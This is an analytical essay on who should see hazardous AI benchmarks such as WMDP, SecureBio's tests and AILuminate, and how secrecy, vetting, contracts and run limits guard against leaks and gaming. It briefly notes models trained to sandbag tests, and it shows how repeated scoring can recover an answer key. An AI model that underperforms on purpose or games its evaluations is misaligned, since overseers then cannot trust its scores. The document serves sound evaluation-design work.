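An earlier benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that existing tests of dangerous knowledge were private, which kept most researchers from studying how to reduce the danger. They wanted to publish their test without giving attackers a guide, so they used proxy questions, which ask about an earlier step, a neighbouring topic or a single component of the dangerous knowledge.

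The team then dropped every question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked each question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay, and the team took legal advice on American export controls. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

A proxy is useful only if scores on it rise and fall with the dangerous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues could check this because they had kept 122 biology questions that they removed as too sensitive. They tested two models on the public and the sensitive questions before and after "unlearning", extra training meant to erase dangerous knowledge. Unlearning cut one model's accuracy on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each model did about as well on the sensitive questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

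This supports the proxy, although it rests on only four comparisons, from two models tested twice, and the same project produced both sets of questions in the same format. The result also raises doubt about the filter. If models trained largely on public text answered the sensitive questions about as accurately as the other questions, the withheld facts were probably not much harder to find.

Developers still use WMDP to show that a new model adds little danger. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of 78.1% on 1,273 biology questions and 64.6% on 408 chemistry questions for its model, lower than those of all three comparison models. This use is fair because, according to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They also say that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine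 the facts into a plan.

Because anyone can download the test, outsiders were able to find a flaw in its questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, found that AI models could often pick the right answer from the four options without seeing the question. Removing the biology questions that three models could guess this way cut nearly a third of them, leaving 868.

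Anyone can also train on the published questions, and filtering out the dangerous ones did not prevent that. A developer may even want a low score on WMDP, and could get one by erasing from its model only the facts needed to answer the published questions. The 122 sensitive questions are a partial defence, because a model altered in this way would still do well on them.

### Why hidden questions discourage gaming

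Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. In support, they cite an early test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. It had probably memorised the older problems. The rest of their case is an argument from economic theory about what a developer will do if it knows the questions.

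Strategic classification is the study of how people change themselves to suit a known rule. If a bank publishes its lending formula, applicants will change whatever the formula counts, whether or not that makes them more likely to repay. In the version for AI, the test maker moves first and chooses a test *f*, which gives each model a score. The developer can then change its model *x* into another model *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), and picks the *x′* that maximizes *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*). Under these assumptions, the developer gains nothing from improving the model in ways the test does not measure.

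Suppose a first-aid test covers two topics out of ten, and a developer has time to improve its model on two. If the test's maker announces the topics, the developer can work on only those and get full marks without improving the other eight. If the maker instead draws the two topics at random and keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, and the chance that the developer has picked both is one in 45. The developer can then be sure of a high score only by improving the model on all ten, which is what the public wanted.

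Truong and colleagues rely here on a theorem by Braverman and Garg (2020), which shows that a judgment must be partly random to strike the best balance between its accuracy and the burden on people who change themselves to suit it. A hidden, changing set of questions supplies this randomness, since the same model may score differently on two occasions.

Contract theory, the economics of rewarding people whose work one cannot fully observe, provides two more arguments. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) showed that when a contract cannot cover some parts of the work because they cannot be verified, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified too. A government cannot easily verify how hard a developer has looked for hidden dangers. If it promises that 90% on a safety test will count as safe, the developer can stop at 90%. The government may do better to leave the threshold open. This differs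 from setting a threshold and hiding it, because the developer can try to guess a hidden threshold.

The other argument, from Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), is about how much each part of a test counts. Imagine a test with a biology half and a chemistry half. The maker announces that one half will count for 80% of the score and the other for 20%, and that a coin toss will decide which. A developer with ten units of effort can put them all into biology and gain either 8 points or 2. If it splits them evenly, it gains 5 points either way. The average gain is 5 points in both cases, so a developer who dislikes risk will work on both halves. Ederer and his colleagues found that such a scheme can beat the best open one if the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the maker which half it finds easier.

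Secrecy can also backfire. Truong and colleagues report that, in theory, hiding a rule can make judgments less accurate, particularly when the rule's maker doesn't know what the people being judged believe the rule to be. People can also pool what they know to work out a hidden rule, and some groups are better placed to do so. A company that has submitted twenty models to the same secret test knows much more about it than a newcomer does. Developers also don't always respond to a published test by gaming it. Publishing the first-aid questions would do some good if it led every company to teach its chatbot that vomiting after a head injury is an emergency.

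Truong and colleagues apply these theorists' ideas to AI benchmarks, which the theorists themselves were not writing about. Applied this way, the ideas support unpredictable tests more than secrecy as such. A fixed set of questions becomes easier to predict with every submission, however well the maker guards the file. Truong and colleagues therefore want makers to rotate the hidden questions, write new ones or limit how often a model can be tested on them.

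None of this requires secrecy about a test's design, which customers need to see before they can interpret a score.

### Five tests compared

The SAT comes closest to what Truong and colleagues recommend. Its owner, the College Board, publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades for different groups of students. Critics can use these to dispute the test's fairness without seeing the questions on upcoming tests.

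NIST has long tested face recognition software in a similar way. It keeps its photographs secret, often even after a test is over, and publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Truong and colleagues rate its openness about design as moderate, because outsiders see little of the specific tasks. Companies submit their software to NIST, so the photographs never have to leave the agency, which is an advantage over most people who test chatbots.

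SEAL, Scale AI's set of rankings based on private questions, excludes models that may have been exposed to the questions through earlier API calls. This rule is sensible when the questions have to be sent to a developer's servers. Scale describes its method and subject areas, but outsiders cannot rerun the test or examine a doubtful question. Truong and colleagues praise the openness of SEAL's method in one passage but elsewhere place it among the tests that are closed in both content and design.

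Stanford's HELM publishes nearly all its prompts, along with the models' outputs and the scoring programs. It covers 42 scenarios with seven measures, such as accuracy and fairness. Publishing this material lets anyone check the results, but it also lets developers train their models on the questions.

Chatbot Arena fits this scheme less well. Its visitors keep writing new prompts, so nobody can memorise the test in advance, but its ranking formula is public and fixed. Truong and colleagues count the formula as content and would hide it, along with the reporting rules. That seems a mistake. Outsiders were able to analyse how private testing affected the Arena because they knew how votes became scores. If the formula were secret, a maker could also adjust it unnoticed to favour a particular developer. A better solution, modelled on the coin toss, may be for the maker to publish the possible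 formulas beforehand, draw one at random, and reveal the draw with the results.

Five cases chosen to illustrate a proposal cannot show that it works better than the alternatives. The SAT also has an advantage over AI benchmarks because the people who take it tend to forget the questions.

### Publishing everything, or nothing

The case for full openness is stronger than makers of secret tests usually acknowledge. Anything hidden gives an advantage to whoever has privileged access, and outsiders can't correct it. Anyone can download WMDP without asking permission and check it for guessable questions, while a private test may contain just as many that no outsider will ever find. Supporters of openness would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. OpenAI tried this in 2023 with Evals, a public collection to which anyone could contribute tests, and rewarded good contributions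 with access to GPT-4. Openness is probably the right policy for subjects such as voting rules or ordinary first aid, where new questions are easy to write.

The first argument for full secrecy is that a published design also helps developers. A company that knows a test contains forty questions on each of five laboratory methods can pay people to write a thousand similar ones. Its model's score will then rise more than the model's general ability. On dangerous subjects, the design may also help an attacker, which is why SecureBio disguised the name of the theme that so many models answered. Finally, some scores are meant for only one reader, such as a government agency deciding whether to restrict a model. The agency can inspect the questions itself and gains little from publishing the design.

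This last argument fails when the public is meant to trust the score. With most independent tests on dangerous subjects, the public has to trust the scores but cannot have all the answers. For these tests, the best starting point is to keep the content private and publish the design, as long as the maker also checks the design for harm.

### Dividing a bank of 360 items

Suppose a university group has written 375 test items about finding faults in laboratory procedures. Its reviewers reject 15 because the questions give away something dangerous. Sixty of the remaining 360 are entirely harmless, and the group publishes them as samples. The other 300 have harmless questions, but their answers could help an attacker. The group randomly selects 200 of these to run on developers' models, without supplying the answers, and holds out the other 100.

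| Items | What developers get | What the public gets | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 samples | Everything | Questions, answers, grading notes and models' replies | What the test is like, and roughly how often its answer key is wrong |
| 200 shared | Questions, and a total score | Scores by broad topic, with margins of error | How the models compare |
| 100 held out | A total score | One score for each model, next to its score on the 200 | Whether a model does suspiciously well on questions its developer could have seen |

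The samples let outsiders check the group's work. If outside specialists find three wrong answers among the 60, the error rate is 5%, which suggests about 15 wrong answers among the other 300. The sample is small, so the real number could be from 3 to about 40. Even this rough estimate is more than most secret tests provide. It assumes that the group took equal care over all the items. Harmless items may also be easier than dangerous ones, so the group should publish models' first-run scores on the samples beside their scores on the rest. After that, it should leave the samples out of the main score, because developers can train on them once they are published.

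The 200 shared items let the public compare models, but they are not fully secret, because the replies come from the developer's own computers. If a model scores 70%, the developer's logs may contain about 140 correct answers mixed with 60 wrong ones. The group should therefore report only totals to the developer, since marks for individual items would show which replies were right and reveal most of the answer key. For the same reason, the public scores should cover broad topics with many items in each.

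The 100 held-out items are useful only while developers cannot read them. Keeping them from the developer of a closed model takes a technical arrangement such as the secure enclave in Google DeepMind's trial. If a model scores 70% on the shared items and 55% on the held-out ones, the 15-point gap is larger than luck would normally produce. With sets of this size, a gap of less than about 12 points is weak evidence. The split was random, which matters because holding out the hardest questions would have made every model look as if it had cheated.

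SecureBio already divides its material in a similar way. Reflection AI received shared versions of several of its tests and must have had the answers too, because it marked the replies itself. SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests.

The group also has to rotate items between sets. After a year it might retire 50 of the shared items, replace them with 50 from the held-out set and write 50 new ones to hold out. No one can gain by gaming the retired items, so the group can publish their questions and let outsiders check the wording behind last year's scores. The answers could still help an attacker, so the group keeps them secret, but it can publish a digital fingerprint of them at the start to prove later that it never changed them.

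## Who may use the test, and on what terms

Suppose four people ask the university group for its 300 unpublished items in the same week. They are an employee of a company that will release a model next month, an adviser to a government minister, a doctoral student who suspects that the test mostly rewards knowing the right vocabulary, and a journalist. Sending everyone the full file would create four new places from which the answers could leak, but if the group refuses everyone, the model goes on sale untested and nobody looks into the student's suspicion.

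Health agencies handle similar requests. The UK Health Security Agency weighs the benefits and risks of the proposed use and checks it against ethical and regulatory duties. It also considers data minimisation, which means giving applicants no more data than their purpose requires. A binding contract then sets out how, when and why they may use the data. A benchmark maker can take the same steps, and should ask about the purpose early, because applicants often don't need the items. The journalist, for example, wants to know which model scored highest, and the group has already published that.

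### What each applicant needs

A developer needs to know how well its model did, and on which broad topics, early enough to make changes. If someone else runs the test, the developer doesn't need the answers. But a developer that wants to test a model every week during training needs a copy it can run and mark itself, and some test makers supply one. SecureBio licensed tests to several frontier companies in 2025, according to *2025 in Review*, by two of its directors (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). A licensed copy is convenient, but the maker has to trust the company with the answers.

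A government institute that may have to advise on whether to restrict a model has a good claim to the questions and the answer key, because it shouldn't base that advice on a score it cannot check. The Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing private datasets only with developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision. Under this rule, a minister's adviser would get the dataset if the minister had to decide about a particular model, but not if the adviser were preparing a speech.

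Evaluators need the most access to the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises them to inspect test items by hand where possible and to compare automatic marking with human judgments on a representative sample. To do this, an evaluator needs the questions, answers and grading notes, and staff qualified to read the replies. An evaluator that only runs the maker's program and reports the total adds little to the maker's own claims.

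Academics' needs vary with their projects. A researcher comparing two ways of erasing dangerous knowledge from a model can use WMDP, which is public. The doctoral student has to read the test items themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would let trusted researchers see detailed methods and analysis but would generally keep private datasets from them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that a wider pool of reviewers could improve the tests if developers reported more detail, and recommends STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need for a meaningful review. Better reports would help the student, but she would still need to see the questions to find badly written ones.

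The group could let her read 50 randomly chosen items on a computer in its office and check her notes for hazardous details before she leaves. If 20 of the 50 test only vocabulary, the share among all 300 items is probably between 28% and 52%. She could publish that finding without including any of the questions.

The public needs the scores, the methods and enough examples to understand what the test is like. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing at least one example question, with dangerous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, according to UK AISI, its British counterpart.

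### SecureBio's handling rules

SecureBio has published the rules it applies to its test material:

- Companies may not train on any part of its tests.
- SecureBio holds some private tests and runs them on behalf of developers and others. It gives companies no solutions or other scoring information for these.
- It reports only overall summary statistics, so that developers cannot pick out particular tasks and tune a model to them.
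- It keeps held-out sets and regularly compares scores on them with scores on the other items.
- It adds canary strings to its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked to the public.
- It may change or refuse an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate.

SecureBio aims to prevent harmful misuse even if a company breaks its contract. This looks achievable for the private tests, because the company never receives the solutions and so cannot leak them. The rules protect less against gaming, since a company that logs the questions could still pay specialists to answer them and train a model on the answers.

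The rule against sharing solutions does not cover the tests that SecureBio licenses to companies or shares with collaborators. SecureBio has promised to disclose from now on which tests are private, shared or public. The training ban in a contract also has to make clear which SecureBio files a company may train a model on, because SecureBio separately supplied companies with training datasets in 2025, along with lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their training data.

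The rules do not cover who is eligible, how many runs an applicant can have or where an applicant can appeal.

### Meta's three groups of tests

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* sorts its biology and chemistry tests into three groups:

- *Public* tests include WMDP and LAB-Bench, a collection of practical research tasks in biology.
- *Private dual-use* tests measure skills that are useful both to scientists and to attackers. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and Molecular Biology Capabilities Test are in this group.
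- *Private high-risk* tests follow the work needed to make a harmful biological agent, or a harmless stand-in for one. This group contains SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and two tests that Meta developed with outside specialists.

SecureBio's descriptions support this sorting. It says the virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, while the human pathogen test focuses on viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse.

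Meta put its two tests in the high-risk group even though their questions are about stand-ins. For one of them, specialists chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, wrote 60 full laboratory procedures for them, and turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions. Meta's caution is sensible, because a stand-in is useful in a test only if knowledge of it also applies to the dangerous organism.

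Meta uses the groups to organise its results, but they could also be used to decide who gets access. Anyone could use the public tests, and vetted researchers could use the dual-use ones. The high-risk tests would go only to people who need them to make a decision. A test's maker would still have to grade the parts of each item separately.

### AILuminate's practice, official and reserve prompts

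MLCommons' AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to people who want help with something harmful or who are vulnerable. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard.

Developers can use the practice set to find and fix problems. MLCommons publishes a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. The official set determines the published grades, and MLCommons keeps it confidential. MLCommons also has reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to check whether developers have tuned their chatbots to the old ones.

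MLCommons also keeps secret which AI models mark the replies and what data it used to train them. A developer that had the marking system could attach it to a chatbot as a filter, block every reply that would lose marks and get a perfect score. The chatbot would still give unsafe replies whenever the marking system failed to recognise them.

This arrangement spares MLCommons from vetting most people interested in the test, because anyone can see 1,200 typical prompts. It suits AILuminate because a request for help with a crime usually reveals little about how to commit it. The university group can publish only its 60 harmless samples, which may differ from the other 300.

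A practice set drawn from the same pool as the official one is also good training material. Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons relies on a licence that prohibits training on the sample prompts, not on signed agreements with developers. But they also report that the public tenth carries a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone reuse the material if they credit the source and does not forbid training. The ban can therefore protect at most the prompts that people have to request.

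### How to vet applicants

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety lightly vet people who request a collection of papers that researchers need for unlearning experiments with WMDP. Applicants fill in an online form with their name, email address, institutions and collaborators, and academics also name the senior researcher in charge of their project. Applicants promise not to share the collection without permission. People with no institution can still apply. Applicants who have received nothing after 24 hours are told to send an email.

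FITBIR's *Access Data* has much stricter conditions. FITBIR, a US government repository of research data on brain injuries, accepts requests only for non-commercial research. Applicants must be permanent employees at about the level of a professor or senior researcher, so postdoctoral fellows, trainees and laboratory technicians cannot apply.

Neither approach would work for every part of a hazardous benchmark. A form that anyone can fill in with invented details is too weak to protect an answer key. FITBIR's ban on commercial use would exclude AI developers, who are the main users of these tests, and its seniority rule would exclude the doctoral student. The light form handles junior researchers better, by recording the senior person responsible for them.

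The checks should become stricter as the material becomes more dangerous. Before sharing the questions without their answers, the university group could confirm the applicant's identity and employer and ask for a one-page description of the project. Before sharing the answers, it could also speak to a specialist who knows the applicant's work, approve each reader by name and inspect where the file will be stored. The group should not give the held-out items to any applicant, however trustworthy.

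The group should also ask about paid work outside a person's main job. A virologist with a university post may spend her evenings writing training answers for an AI company. She might reproduce a test item from memory without meaning to, and the group would miss this risk if it asked only for her main employer.

Vetting cannot reveal what somebody intends to do, and a determined attacker with a real university job would pass most of these checks. Vetting still reduces the number of copies and records who has them. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, makes this argument about pathogen data. She told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access", but that nobody should post such data where people can download it without leaving a trace.

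### What they sign

A contract to use the test should bind the organisation as well as the person who requests it. NIH's *RADx Data Hub Data Use Agreement*, which covers health research data held by the American government, binds both the lead researcher and their institution, and an authorised official signs for the institution. The institution can discipline a careless researcher, and it is still bound if the researcher leaves. At an AI company, the safety staff who request a test may have no authority over the people who choose the training data, so the test's maker needs a signature from someone who manages both groups.

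The contract should state the purpose, the approved readers, how long they may keep the material and how quickly they must report a leak. It should also ban training on the test items and other ways of raising a score without making the chatbot safer. Ghosh and colleagues write that MLCommons discourages any technique likely to raise a score without a corresponding improvement in safety. For example, a developer may not study AILuminate's hazard topics and tune its chatbot to refuse questions about them selectively. A ban that covered only the test items would allow this, and would also allow a company to commission close imitations of the items and train on those.

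MLCommons also controls how developers advertise their results. The advertised product must have the same weights, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and safety features as the tested system, so that a company cannot use a safer chatbot's grade to sell a less safe one. Developers must state which version of the benchmark they used and label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

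Another useful clause comes from GISAID, a database laboratories use to share virus genomes. GISAID (2026) quotes an agreement in which the operator of a public dashboard promised that nobody else could use the dashboard to obtain the original data or any data from which it could be reconstructed. A benchmark contract could similarly forbid applicants from working out the answer key from their scores.

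Some contracts also restrict evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the results. This gives OpenAI more control than developers have under SecureBio's rules, which do not let them remove a poor result. A benchmark maker should accept the same limit, so it can ask to check the doctoral student's paper for hazardous details but should have no right to approve her conclusions.

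### Why summary scores need a limit on runs

Reporting only a total seems to keep the answers safe, but a person who can submit as many sets of answers as they like can work out the whole key. Suppose an applicant has 200 questions, each with four options of which one is right, and the maker will mark any set of answers and return the total. She answers A to everything and scores 52. She then changes her answer to question 1 from A to B:

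- If the total rises to 53, the right answer is B.
- If it falls to 51, the right answer was A.
- If it stays at 52, the right answer is C or D. She tries C, and the total shows which it is.

After the initial submission, each question takes at most two more, so she needs at most 1 + 2 × 200 = 401 submissions to recover the whole key. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four options, she needs about 301.

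Publishing scores by topic makes this much faster. If the maker reports separate totals for ten topics with 20 questions each, the submitter can change one answer in every topic at once. She then needs at most 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 submissions.

She could also save submissions by changing many answers at once, but no method can guarantee the full key from fewer than 53 totals. There are 4²⁰⁰ possible keys, and each total has 201 possible values, so *n* totals can distinguish at most 201ⁿ keys. Five totals contain less than a tenth of the information in the key. But a company whose model already answers most questions correctly could use a few runs to settle some of the answers it is unsure about.

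A developer can commit fraud even when an outside evaluator runs the test through an API, by recognising the questions and sending back prepared answers. A company that commits no fraud can still gain from repeated runs by publishing only its best score, as the private testing on Chatbot Arena showed.

The maker should therefore limit the number of runs, perhaps to five a year, and count runs on every version of a model toward that limit. The limit has to apply to the whole company, since otherwise employees could get extra runs by opening separate accounts. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons prevents unlimited runs by not allowing evaluation on demand, but they list a very small limit on developers' runs among the precautions it has not adopted.

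Reporting less precise results also helps. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives grades from Poor to Excellent. A chatbot earns "Good" if its rate of rule-breaking is 0.5 to 1.5 times that of a reference based on two small, freely downloadable models. This band is so wide that one changed reply will seldom move a chatbot out of it. But one reply can change the grade if the score is at the edge of a band, so a test maker that reports grades still needs to limit the number of runs.

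### Whether anyone can enforce the contract

A court cannot make a leaked answer key secret again. It may also be hard to prove that a company broke its promise, because a high score could mean either that the company trained on the test or that it built a better model. A university with a small legal budget is unlikely to sue a large company over this, especially one in another country.

For this reason, a contract should be the second safeguard, after withholding whatever the applicant doesn't need. Benchmark makers can also impose penalties without going to court. MLCommons can restrict a developer's use of its trademarks, correct misleading claims in public or ban the developer permanently. It checks compliance by technical means and by asking developers for periodic declarations.

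Ghosh and colleagues write that even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. This seems too harsh, because a company that finds test items in its training data by mistake then has a reason to say nothing. A ban also keeps the public from learning how safe the company's chatbots are. It would be better to require the company to pay for replacement items, mark its old score as unreliable, and keep bans for companies that conceal a violation.

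GISAID's penalties are more proportionate. It cut off several users' automatic data feeds but let them keep the access that every registered user has, according to its *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026). One had shared login details with other people. Another had promised a dashboard with only aggregate data, but the dashboard let visitors download details of more than 17 million viruses. GISAID says it found such violations through audits, so a benchmark maker should also reserve the right to inspect how applicants use its material.

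### Who gets shut out

Vetting favours people with well-known employers. A three-person laboratory may have no secure room or lawyer, and a researcher in Nairobi may have no contacts whom a benchmark maker in Boston would recognise. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may seem risky because they cannot control how people use their models after release. Choosing whom to test can also favour the well connected. For AILuminate's first results, MLCommons chose the four companies of greatest public interest and others such as Mistral, and let its sponsors ask to be included.

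Some of these barriers are financial. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, recommends that funders give developers who control access to biological AI tools cheap or free computing to host them. Funders could similarly support benchmarks by paying for a secure computer system that small laboratories can use remotely. Foreign researchers could name a university or national academy to vouch for them, although legal limits on sharing may still exclude some of them from some material.

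Excluding open-weight developers would be a mistake. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the best safeguards on closed models achieve little if an attacker can download a capable model that refuses almost nothing. Open-weight models are also the safest to test, because the developer never has to see the questions. The test should take place before release, while the developer can still fix or withhold the model, so the developer has to lend the unreleased weights to the test's maker.

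Applicants who need only a score can ask the test's maker to run it for them. They supply the model and get back a total, so they don't need a secure room, and the maker needs to know much less about them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an example of how this can work. OpenAI switched off its filters for biological content and suggested how to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio reported a score of 68% on World-Class Bio, its test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

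Running tests for other people takes staff time. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had access to the model for one week. In addition to the automated tests, three specialists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. A test maker cannot do this for everyone, and if it charges the full cost, small laboratories will again be unable to get access. It could offer them only the automated tests at a reduced price and publish its rules for who goes first.

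### Gatekeepers and their critics

Whoever controls access to a test can obstruct its critics. A maker could reject the doctoral student because she might embarrass it, but tell her that the items are too dangerous to share. She would find this hard to dispute because she hasn't seen the items.

Some people who lost their GISAID data feeds have complained that it cut them off without justification. GISAID calls these complaints disinformation from a small but vocal group. By its own account, one developer lost a feed mainly because few people were still downloading the files made from it, which is not misconduct. Another developer appealed, and GISAID's Compliance Board upheld the decision. But members of that board had also given guidance on the audits, so the appeal was not fully independent. GISAID may have been right in every case, but an outsider cannot tell from its account, which doesn't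 name the people involved or give their side.

A benchmark maker can avoid much of this suspicion by giving written reasons within a fixed time and publishing how many applications it refuses each year. Appeals should go to people the maker does not employ and cannot dismiss, such as two scientists from other universities and a security specialist. They must be able to read the disputed items so they can judge the danger themselves. They should also be able to order something between full access and refusal.

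Running the test for the student would not help her, because she already has the scores and wants to know whether they mean anything. If the group refuses to let her read 50 items, the panel could have a specialist from outside the group read them and answer her questions in writing.

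## What governments require, forbid and keep secret

A benchmark maker can set its own terms only within the law. A government can require companies to have their models tested, or make it a crime to hold the test material. It can also use a test that somebody else wrote, for instance to decide whether a ministry should buy a model, or write its own and keep the questions secret, usually because they draw on intelligence.

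Organizations outside government already design tests for government use. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, by contrast, relies on the agency's own data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

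If a government keeps its own test secret and also uses it to decide whether a company may sell a model, the company, the courts and the public have to accept a result they cannot check.

### What the European Union asks of developers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, based partly on benchmark results. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods and document their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act does not name a benchmark or require an outsider to write one.

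A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. Signatories must test their models for systemic risks and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. A qualified evaluator knows the subject, can keep information secure and has agreed to protect business secrets.

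The Code lets a company go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early and found nobody qualified, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a great deal on hazardous subjects, where few people are qualified and a company could set its requirements so high that nobody meets them.

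Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including a version with few safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' questions or the model's replies without permission, and may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. For a benchmark maker, the training ban is probably the most valuable part of the Code, because a regulator can ask about it and the maker doesn't have to negotiate it with each company. The ban doesn't keep the questions secret, though, and a signatory may still store and study the results to reduce risk.

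The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access from the developer. An evaluator working for the AI Office does not need the developer's invitation and has less reason to worry about not being invited again.

### Whether the available benchmarks fit the rules

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, doubt that benchmarks are ready for this. Their review sorts published criticism of benchmarks into nine kinds of problem. One is poor documentation, which often makes it hard to find out who made a dataset, when and how. They cite a study of prominent computer vision papers, which found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets came from work on another task.

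Other problems affect what a score means. Most benchmarks test a model once, on text, although many models now handle images and work alongside people and other software. A developer can train a model to deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores on some safety benchmarks mostly rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as safer.

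Eriksson and colleagues included only publications mainly about the failings of benchmarks, so their review cannot show how common those failings are. They started from one critical paper published in 2021, then followed its references and the works that cited it. Nearly 55% of the publications they included dated from 2023 or later. They conclude that benchmarks should face the same transparency demands as AI models. The maker of a hazardous test can meet those demands for the test's design but not for its content.

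Even a well-made benchmark is of little use to a regulator if it measures the wrong thing. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how many benchmark questions relate to each of the 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that, according to the Code, could contribute to systemic risk. They gathered 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, used an AI model to sort them into the Code's categories, and compared the model's judgments with human ones on a sample of 597 questions.

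On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to "hallucinate" (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The other 20 categories together made up about 7%. No questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or AI that carries out AI research by itself.

These figures are weaker evidence about testing as a whole than they seem. The researchers list SecureBio's tests among those that leading developers use, but left them out of the analysis, along with tests of programming. They count 115,700 questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test that has about 14,000. The total matches only if one adds roughly 100,000 practice questions that the test's makers supplied for training. So about half of all the questions in the study are not test questions. The hallucination category is also very broad, since a model can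 confidently give a wrong answer to almost any factual question.

The zeros are more convincing, because they fit what these six benchmarks are for. A general knowledge quiz, for example, isn't designed to test whether a model would copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to comply with the Act. That seems right, because a company could report excellent scores on all six and still tell the AI Office almost nothing about the dangers the Office is most concerned about.

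### The American testing programme

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

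The order also called for a voluntary framework, which it did not describe as classified. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model. The developer can also help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

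Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release by other means when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit discussed below. The company complied by switching both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

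*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic before the framework existed. But companies that saw Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon may not feel free to refuse a test.

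The United States already had a more open testing body. According to NIST, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with leading developers to examine their models before release. CAISI also published some of its findings. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

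The objections came from both parties. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted in a letter that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed out that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid them, and that open findings help other researchers.

Despite the halt, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited this assessment in a letter and complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its own AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study both. Khanna also noted that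 CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days.

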